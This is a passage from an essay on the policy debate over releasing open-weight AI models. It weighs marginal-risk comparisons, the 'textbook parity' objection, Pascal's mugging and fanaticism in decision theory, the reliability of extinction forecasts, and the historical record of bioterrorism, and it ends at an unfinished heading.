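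| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites remove known images, but the software is widespread |
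| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of a specific person, and real cases exist |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

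The two verdicts show that the framework does not always excuse open models. Photoshop and an open image model can both be used to make fake sexual images, but the model requires much less skill from the user. This is a large difference in the step-by-step comparison, and it would be missed in a loose parity argument.

The low figure for software flaws dates from 2024 and was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs checking again, because by August 2026 Astral Codex Ten described AI as very good, and perhaps superhuman, at hacking.

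Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to assess seven published studies of misuse, on subjects including disinformation, voice-cloning scams and biosecurity, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. But such a study cannot show, on its own, that open models increase the risk to society. These six studies therefore had not made the case against open release, though their gaps do not show that open release was safe.

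They acknowledged that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh the added risks against the benefits of release, or consider what the world loses if the model stays private. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Supporters of caution may see this as a serious gap for a new technology. But unknown dangers alone cannot justify treating models differently, because nobody can list the unknown dangers of a search engine or a new laboratory technique either.

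Developers have since used such comparisons. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with existing ones, including the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene after release. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what already exists. It also warned that a comparison on the day of release can miss harm that appears after users fine-tune the model.

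OpenAI compared its model with other models, while Zuckerberg in 2023 used the internet as the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing models can be useful, but argues that an open release must not depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release, because small increases compound. The internet without AI is the better baseline for the parity argument, because the critics claim that models resemble ordinary sources of knowledge.

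### Testing the charge with numbers

The five-line argument at the start of this section fails because line 1 requires only some added chance of catastrophe, which the textbook and the genome both create. Anyone who accepts line 4 would have to withhold them too. Appealing to irreversibility does not help, because a published genome is as hard to recall as a set of released weights.

The cost-benefit version replaces line 4 with a comparison. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe that X adds, *L* the number of deaths in the catastrophe, and *B* the number of lives that X saves through its benefits. The rule is to withhold X if *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than the break-even chance, *B* ÷ *L*. The table applies the rule to four cases. All the figures are invented, and the catastrophe kills 10 million people in every row.

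| X | Added chance, per million | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Break-even chance, per million | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One virology textbook | 0.001 | 0.01 | 50 | 5 | Publish |
| All published virology | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Publish |
| Model A | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | Withhold |
| Model B | 10 | 100 | 400 | 40 | Release |

With these figures, the rule blocks Model A but not the textbook. Both add some risk and neither can be withdrawn once released, but the textbook's added chance of catastrophe would have to be 5,000 times larger to reach the break-even point. The parity objection works against the cost-benefit version of the argument only if the quantities are comparable, which they are not in this example.

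The table includes a row for all published virology because a critic may reasonably say that one textbook is too easy a case. Hardly anyone could engineer a virus without the published science, so the whole literature might well add more risk than any single model. In the table it adds ten times as much as Model A. The rule still favours publication, because medicine depends on virology. A defender of the rule therefore needs to claim only that models have smaller benefits relative to their risks than science does, not that models are more dangerous.

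That claim may be wrong. If Model A saved 2,000 lives by speeding up drug research, the rule would favour releasing it. If its added chance were ten times smaller, it would be the same as Model B. But disagreeing about these numbers does not show that the reasoning proves too much.

The objection applies again if the comparison uses different standards of evidence for harms and benefits. Suppose someone gives Model A a 100-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe just because nobody can rule it out. A critic can then give the textbook the same chance for the same reason. The textbook would cause 1,000 expected deaths and save 50 lives, so the rule would ban it.

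A better approach is to start from the historical record, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The first step is to estimate the risk without language models, using past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and to ask specialists to review the results. The second is to estimate how much the models add. Virology textbooks have been on sale for generations, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. A low median does not rule out a rare disaster, but the long record makes it hard to believe that textbooks add a very large amount of risk. There is no record of similar length for powerful open models, so their row in the table is much more of a guess.

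The objection is stronger against the ruin version, which does not count lives saved. If the catastrophe were extinction and both chances were high enough to count, the rule would ban all published virology along with Model A. To avoid this, its supporters need to identify a danger that books do not pose. One candidate, from Mowshowitz, is the loss of human control over extremely capable AI, since no textbook can act on its own. But this reply applies only to models that could plausibly cause such a loss, and it does not help someone whose only worry is a pandemic.

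### Three possible replies

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a model differs from a textbook or search engine because it answers a novice's questions, finds the mistake in a failed experiment, or does part of the work itself. 1a3orn's rewritten passage about Google shows that listing such features is not enough, because search engines have some of them too. Supporters need to show that the difference is large, preferably by comparing people who use the model with a group that has only books and the internet. They would also have to change their minds about any model that turns out to add little.

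Another reply is to accept that some publications should be restricted too. A person who would withhold a model because it gives clear instructions for making a dangerous virus can consistently say the same about a manual with those instructions. Senator Dianne Feinstein took a similar position when she pushed to make it illegal to publish bomb recipes on the internet, which set off a national debate about censorship, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The reply is plausible for a detailed weapons manual but much less so for an introductory textbook, so anyone who gives it has to say where the restrictions would stop.

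The remaining reply is to change the rule. The cost-benefit version already does this by counting the size of the risk and the benefits. Howard would go further and regulate what people do with a model, while Zuckerberg would focus on dangerous materials. Both proposals would not restrict textbooks, but they would also leave the weights available to anyone, so they depend on stopping an attacker later. A government could instead write a rule that applies only to AI models, which would exempt textbooks by definition, but critics could still fairly ask what justifies treating models differently.

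## The objection that the reasoning is a Pascal's mugging

Expected harm has no upper limit. If an analyst makes an imagined disaster a thousand times worse and leaves its probability unchanged, the expected harm also becomes a thousand times larger. Critics who compare the case against open weights to Pascal's mugging argue that nobody should trust a method in which any disaster, however improbable, outweighs everything else once someone describes it as large enough. Their objection does not require showing that a textbook is as dangerous as a model.

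### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless given five dollars. In this shorthand for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of powers containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

Yudkowsky had in mind a formal method of assigning probabilities in which a hypothesis is less likely the more information it takes to describe. This makes magic powers very unlikely, but adding one more arrow makes the number of victims unimaginably larger while barely lengthening the description, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat and keep the money, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay. He admitted that he had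 no satisfactory solution.

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal refuses at first because he sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal replies that so large a payment is much less likely.

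The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal concedes a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 expected happy days

The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so he expects to gain 99 and hands it over.

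Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had continued to lower the probability as the promise grew. The table below uses invented figures to compare a Pascal who lowers it slowly with one who lowers it in proportion to the promise.

| Happy days promised | Chance, lowered slowly | Expected days | Chance, lowered in proportion | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
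| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 0.001 |

The slow Pascal pays once the mugger promises a billion days, even though he trusts the mugger less with each offer, while the other Pascal never pays.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), Pascal tries the second approach. He sets the chance of receiving *x* days at 1 in 1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000), which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that 2^*x* colleagues are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected reward unlimited again. Pascal can choose a steeper formula, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

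The same check applies to catastrophes. If only the deaths of people alive now count, a pandemic that kills all 8 billion is about 270 times as bad as one that kills 30 million. It therefore adds more expected harm only if it is more than 1/270 as likely. Someone who imagines a worse disaster without re-estimating its probability repeats Pascal's mistake.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

The problem arises even without multiplying probabilities by values. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999.

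| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 to the power of 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 to the power of 10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 to the power of 50,000 | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |

Every trade looks excellent on its own, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of these awkward features:

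- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit and any chance, however tiny, there is some larger benefit that is worth more at that chance. A reckless person is happy with the last ticket. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point a tiny drop in the chance matters so much that no increase in the reward can make up for it. A timid person turns down one of the trades, even if the devil offers a trillion times as many years.
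- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Each ticket is then better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

The dilemma also arises for harms. A reckless planner would accept a guaranteed loss of any size to avoid a minuscule chance of something sufficiently worse. A timid planner would sometimes refuse to swap a possible disaster for one that was very slightly more likely but vastly smaller. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend for harms than for benefits.

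Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, responded that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. This is an attractive way out of the devil's bargain, but a policymaker would still need to know when decision theory stops working, because the same arithmetic gives sensible answers about seat belts and vaccines.

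### Ways to refuse the mugger

One way to refuse is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require such a cap. If no reward can be worth more than a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of one is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, which is too little to justify Pascal handing over his wallet.

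A limit on how good or bad outcomes can be causes trouble when outcomes come close to it. Suppose that no outcome can be worse than minus 1,000,000, and that a large number of miserable lives already comes to minus 999,999.9. Any number of further miserable lives can then subtract at most 0.1, so a chance of a lollipop worth 0.2 can compensate for an equal chance of billions more miserable lives. Kosonen uses an example of this kind and calls the result ethically untenable. Beckstead and Thomas add that the value of an action would depend on remote events. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the world might already be near the upper limit, and helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

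Another way to avoid the mugging is to ignore any probability below a floor. Kosonen collects several proposed floors. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Monton's floor, Bostrom's Pascal would keep his money, because he put the chance that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. But a Pascal who put it at 1 in 1 quadrillion could still be mugged, and his decision to pay would look just as foolish.

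The result also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic is ten times Buffon's floor. Spread over 365 days, it is about 1 in 365,000 a day, which is below even Condorcet's. Someone who considered the risk one day at a time could always ignore it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version that sets aside the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. This version gives the same result however finely one divides the outcomes, but it excludes tail risks by design.

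Small risks can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines a world with many asteroid defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. If each operator ignores that chance and does nothing, the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. AI developers could make the same mistake if each ignored the small risk from its own release. They could avoid this mistake by considering the combined risk of all their releases, but whether one developer should hold back would then depend on how many others faced the same choice.

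A person who ignores small chances may even pay for something they could have had for free. Kosonen shows this with lottery tickets, for a rule closely related to the floor. Ticket B pays a modest prize for at least five correct numbers, and ticket A pays a fortune for all seven. A player who holds B ignores the chance of seven correct numbers, so A looks worthless. But if the player gets five right, the chance of all seven will no longer be negligible, and the player will want to swap B for A. The player foresees this and pays now to remove the option to swap, although refusing to swap would have been free.

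One could also accept fanaticism, the view that for any modest sure good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson defends this view in *In defence of fanaticism*, which asks the reader to choose between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and spending it on speculative research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. In an expected-value calculation, a gamble with a 1 in 1 trillion chance of success would have to save more than a trillion lives to beat saving one life for certain.

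Wilkinson, though, defends fanaticism without relying on expected-value theory. He argues that people who reject it have to accept worse things, such as letting their decisions depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

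Kosonen uses a story about Satan to illustrate the downside of accepting fanaticism. Satan offers to toss a coin heavily biased toward tails. If it lands heads, he will create an immense number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He repeats the offer every fifty years. A fanatic accepts every time, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a narrower version of the view that applies only to rescues.

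Kosonen concludes that all the main approaches to tiny probabilities of vast value have implausible implications, and some careful philosophers accept the fanatical view that such probabilities can outweigh a certain but modest good. Calling an argument a Pascal's mugging therefore does not refute it. But an argument of this kind needs a highly controversial premise, and a government would want a less controversial basis for restricting what people may publish.

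### Which arguments about open weights are muggings

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes apply the term to any argument with high stakes. A Pascal's mugging also requires a very small probability. People buy fire insurance and wear seat belts to guard against unlikely disasters, and nobody considers those precautions examples of Pascal's mugging.

Greenblatt's pandemic estimate counts only people now alive, and his added 0.1% chance a year would come to about 5% over 50 years, far higher than the odds in Bostrom's story. The forecasts of around 1% or 2% from Righetti, the surveyed experts and Mowshowitz are also ordinary probabilities. These estimates may be badly wrong, but the problem would then be the evidence behind them, not a reliance on tiny probabilities.

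The chance that a single release makes the difference can be much smaller. If that chance is 1 in 50,000, Buffon would ignore it, but Condorcet would not. Even a chance this small does not make the argument a mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum entry compares work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, to voting in an election. One vote rarely decides the result, but many people vote anyway, and few would call their reasons Pascalian.

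A calculation that counts everyone who might ever live can be different. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger meets Pascal's descendant, also called Pascal, in a pub and warns him that a secret organisation is about to release an engineered plague that will end humanity. The mugger says a brewery that also makes vaccines could stop it but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a 1 in 1 billion chance of being real and, if it is, the brewery story a 1 in 1 million chance of being true. The chance that both are true is therefore 1 in 1 quadrillion. But if humanity survives, 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten expected lives.

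Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance at 99%. That lowers the pint's value to a tenth of a life, which still seems worth £2. It also follows that someone who thinks early extinction is likely should expect fewer future lives, and so less benefit from protecting them.

Counting only people alive today is a simple way to see how much an argument depends on the distant future. The table does this for Balfour's pint and for a hypothetical release with a 1 in 1 trillion chance of causing extinction, and compares them with Greenblatt's basic calculation. It leaves out Pascal's final 99% adjustment.

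| Case | Chance | Expected lives, present people only | Expected lives, with 10 quadrillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's pandemic | 1 in 1,000 a year | 30,000 a year | Not needed |
| Balfour's pint | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 0.000008 | 10 |
| Invented release | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |

If future people aren't counted, the pint is a poor buy, because at Wilkinson's price of $2,000 a life, £2 spent on bednets would do more than a hundred times as much good. The case against the invented release fails for the same reason. If future people are counted, the release would have to save 10,000 lives to justify itself, and so would a virology textbook, if someone assigned it the same chance of causing extinction. Hardly any single book could do that, so the reasoning that is compared to a mugging would also rule out almost any textbook assigned that chance.

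None of the main arguments for withholding weights has quite this form. Seger and colleagues weighed risks against benefits, and Amodei asked for tests. Mowshowitz's argument about artificial general intelligence comes closer because the stakes include humanity's whole future, but he expects disaster if anyone can run such a system without restrictions. The bare claim that nobody can rule out extinction and that extinction would be infinitely bad does have this form.

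Counting future people is not a mistake in itself. Longtermists hold that the most important decisions matter mainly because of their effects on the far future, and Kosonen argues that this view can hold even if people ignore tiny probabilities. A longtermist who believes there is a 1% chance of extinction is not being mugged. The objection applies when the conclusion stays the same however small the probability becomes.

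### A bar that falls as the damage rises

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) wants people to remember a rule that seems to support the opposite conclusion: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, so he was discussing the danger of AI in general rather than open weights.

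Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

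Price does not give a formula for how far the bar should fall. Suppose it falls in exact proportion to the damage, starting from a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that kills 200 people. For a disaster that kills 8 billion, the bar is 1 in 400 trillion. Balfour's Pascal gives the plague a 1 in 1 billion chance, far above the bar, so he should take the plague itself seriously. But the pint helps only if the story about the brewery is also true, and the joint chance of 1 in 1 quadrillion is just below the bar, so he can ignore the request for a drink. If the disaster also prevents 10 quadrillion future lives, the bar drops to about 1 in 500 quintillion, and he can no longer ignore the request. A rule that lets the bar fall without limit is therefore open to Pascal's mugging.

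Price's other advice partly protects him from this objection. He tells decision-makers to listen to people with relevant training or experience, which a stranger in a pub lacks, and he points out that leading AI scientists are among those who worry. He is also mainly discussing which risks deserve attention. A low bar makes sense for investigating an unlikely danger, since a few weeks of work is a small sacrifice, but banning the release of a useful model is a much larger one and needs a higher bar.

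The rule works less well as a burden of proof. Price thinks that anyone who wants to set aside a catastrophic risk must meet an exceedingly high standard. A developer who relied on experience alone would need about 30 million comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10 million per release. Neither a developer nor the publisher of a virology textbook can offer that record, so if people who want to publish must prove such a low risk, the textbook can't be published either.

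### Tail risks on both sides

If a low bar applies to the dangers of release, it must also apply to the dangers of restriction. Howard feared that concentrating power could destroy society. He thought that if AI never became overwhelmingly powerful, rules on developing models would be unnecessary and regrettable, but bearable. If it did, the few companies with full access could use their models to build better ones and leave everyone else behind. Others would try to steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, or spend about $100 million to train their own. He warned that these groups could become more powerful than any state, and thought history showed such gaps in power leading to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

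Howard also argued that a government could not enforce limits on training without watching personal computers, because people could pool their gaming hardware to train a model. He warned that the effects of such rules might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz worries about surveillance and dictatorship too, but expects them if developers release extremely capable models.

Howard was therefore describing another enormous, possibly permanent catastrophe of uncertain probability. A rule against any action that might lead to such a catastrophe would forbid both releasing the weights and restricting them. Governments have to do one or the other, so they could not follow the rule.

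Pascal's wager, his argument for believing in God, met a similar difficulty. Critics replied that there are many possible gods, and that one of them might reward only atheists. An infinite reward for disbelief would then offset the infinite reward for belief, so the wager would give no reason to choose either. If the dangers of release and restriction cancel in the same way, policymakers could ignore both and weigh only ordinary harms and benefits.

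Hiller and Hasan think a reply of this kind defeats the mugger. A second stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the first. The mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the chance that he will keep his own promise. Pascal has no reason to think the second stranger's reward is less likely, so he can ignore both possibilities.

Finite risks in opposite directions do not automatically cancel. Yudkowsky noted that with stakes as high as those in his example, any slight difference between the probabilities would decide what to do. Suppose buying the pint in Balfour's example has a 1.1 in 1 quadrillion chance of saving humanity, and refusing has a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance. With 10 quadrillion lives at stake, the difference amounts to one expected life saved. Balfour's mugger uses this point to make Pascal's life miserable. Even Pascal's choice of grocery shop matters,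 because one route brings him closer to a diplomat whose death in a car crash might lead to nuclear war.

Hiller and Hasan accept that only symmetrical possibilities cancel each other out. Their Pascal ignores the mugger's promise but still steps away from him, because standing close makes him more likely to get knocked out. He also counts the small harm from driving a car that emits greenhouse gases, because his emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better. A small risk deserves weight if there is some reason to think that one choice makes it more likely than the other does.

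The risks of open and closed models depend on different facts, which people can investigate, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal. The risk of a pandemic from open models depends on how many people want to make a virus and how much a model helps them. With closed models, the risk is a dangerous concentration of power, which depends on who controls the best models and whether laws and competitors can restrain them.

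A supporter of restrictions therefore has to estimate the risks of both release and restriction. If concentrated control led to a war that killed 300 million people, a restriction that raised the yearly chance of that war by 0.01 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, the same number as in Greenblatt's basic calculation. Someone who accepts an expert's guess of 0.1% for a pandemic cannot dismiss a guess of 0.01% for such a war merely because it is small.

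Howard gave no probability for his catastrophe, and his side has to meet the same standard of marginal risk as the other side. A few companies already control the strongest models, so the case against a particular restriction depends on how much more power it would give them. Withholding one model that can help make a virus, while hundreds of others stay open, would probably give them little. A licensing system for every capable model, which Howard opposed, could give them much more.

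## Whether the probabilities are good enough to act on

A 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic is too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, but Greenblatt's figure is still one person's estimate. If the true number could be ten times higher or a hundred times lower, a government has little basis for deciding whether to restrict a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this objection to forecasts of human extinction caused by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They objected to governments using such forecasts to justify policy, but not to making them as an academic exercise or to companies using them privately.

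Their reason is partly political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It owes the public an explanation, especially when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall mostly on certain groups. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models. A small company whose product runs on a free model could fairly ask how the government arrived at its probability.

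### Where a probability can come from

Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction by AI has no comparable reference class. People have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

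A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

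Without cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants, including AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

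| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' median estimate amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 75th percentile to 960 million. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, and no quantitative models. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

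### Why a good track record is not enough

A government that relies on the forecasters who have been right most often may still get poor estimates of rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it exactly, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%. G therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

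F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very long time to tell from their scores. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table shows the calculation for both scores, using Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figure for how much luck affects each.

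| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead on events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| F's average lead over all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Typical effect of luck on one score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Forecasts needed to see the difference | About a hundred million | About a trillion |

The lead is tiny because F and G disagree about only 1 event in 100, where G's forecast is 1% and the true probability averages 0.5%. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it 12,000 times smaller, from 0.3 to 0.000025, takes 12,000 squared, or 144 million, forecasts. With the Brier score, it takes thousands of times more, because that score squares the error and the square of half a percentage point is almost nothing. If G's lowest forecast were 0.1%, it would take about 10,000 times as many forecasts with the logarithmic score.

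However, these huge numbers depend on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all those questions were also about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. G's forecasts would imply that ten of the 1,000 events should happen, but only about five would. Overestimates of rare events can therefore be detected when there is a large reference class of similar events to check. The real obstacle to checking extinction forecasts is that they have no such reference class.

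Narayanan and Kapoor add that logarithmic scoring penalizes underestimates much more harshly than overestimates. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability can never recover their score if it happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report a number near the top of their range. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the best report is the average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may better express what the forecaster believes. But the average is the right number for calculating expected harm, because a 50% chance of a 1% risk is a 0.5% risk.

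### What the record of bioterrorism can support

AI has never caused an extinction, but people have tried to use disease as a weapon many times. *Bioterrorism*, an analysis of the Global Terrorism Database, found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, about 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. They killed 9 people and injured 806. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a different list of 42 incidents, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. *Going Viral*, an article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism, found no evidence that terrorists had ever succeeded in a mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent.

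A few groups made serious efforts to kill large numbers of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent around $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to Righetti, and failed several times to make biological agents before it turned to the nerve gas sarin. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the cult wanted to cause human extinction. In 1970s Chicago, a group called RISE hoped to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists.

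States have done more harm with biological weapons than small groups have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 known or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000. One Japanese attack in China started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. This suggests that a lack of skill and resources has kept small groups from doing as much harm, and AI might weaken that protection.

The public record probably misses many attempts. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. AI companies now see some early signs of interest that would never appear in a terrorism database. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries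 while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, though such requests are far from attacks.

Even a complete record would be weak evidence about the worst outcomes, because the harm is heavy-tailed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack with ten times as many casualties is about a third as likely, so the larger attacks account for roughly three times as much expected harm. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, most of the expected deaths come from attacks so rare that a few decades of records would probably contain none. Deaths from terrorism in general are also concentrated in rare, large attacks, and the September 11 attacks account for the vast majority of American terrorism deaths.

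The next table shows how likely we would be to go 50 years without an engineered pandemic at different levels of risk. It assumes that the risk stays constant and that such a pandemic would kill 30 million people.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Chance of 50 quiet years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 61% | 300,000 |
| 6% | 5% | 1,800,000 |

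Fifty years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a yearly risk of 6%, but they hardly help distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Almost all of those years also came before powerful AI, so they cannot show how much AI adds to the risk.

Heavy tails can mislead in the other direction too. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the pattern to attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people, and got a yearly extinction risk from bioterrorism of about 1.4 in a million. No attack in the data comes near that size, and they describe their estimates as rough guesses. Righetti's work shows how much the results depend on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

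Righetti's model also shows which parts of an estimate have data behind them. Researchers know roughly how many people have science degrees and how deadly natural epidemics have been, but much less about how many people would try to make a virus. Past attempts to get unconventional weapons suggest one attempt a year for every 100 million science graduates. A comparison with plots against American presidents suggests ten times as many. Some experts and superforecasters he surveyed gave answers up to 10,000 times the lowest figure, though he thought some had misread the question.

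The probability of bioterrorism is therefore harder to estimate than that of car accidents, but easier than that of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker against the pandemic estimates, but it still applies to their most important inputs.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

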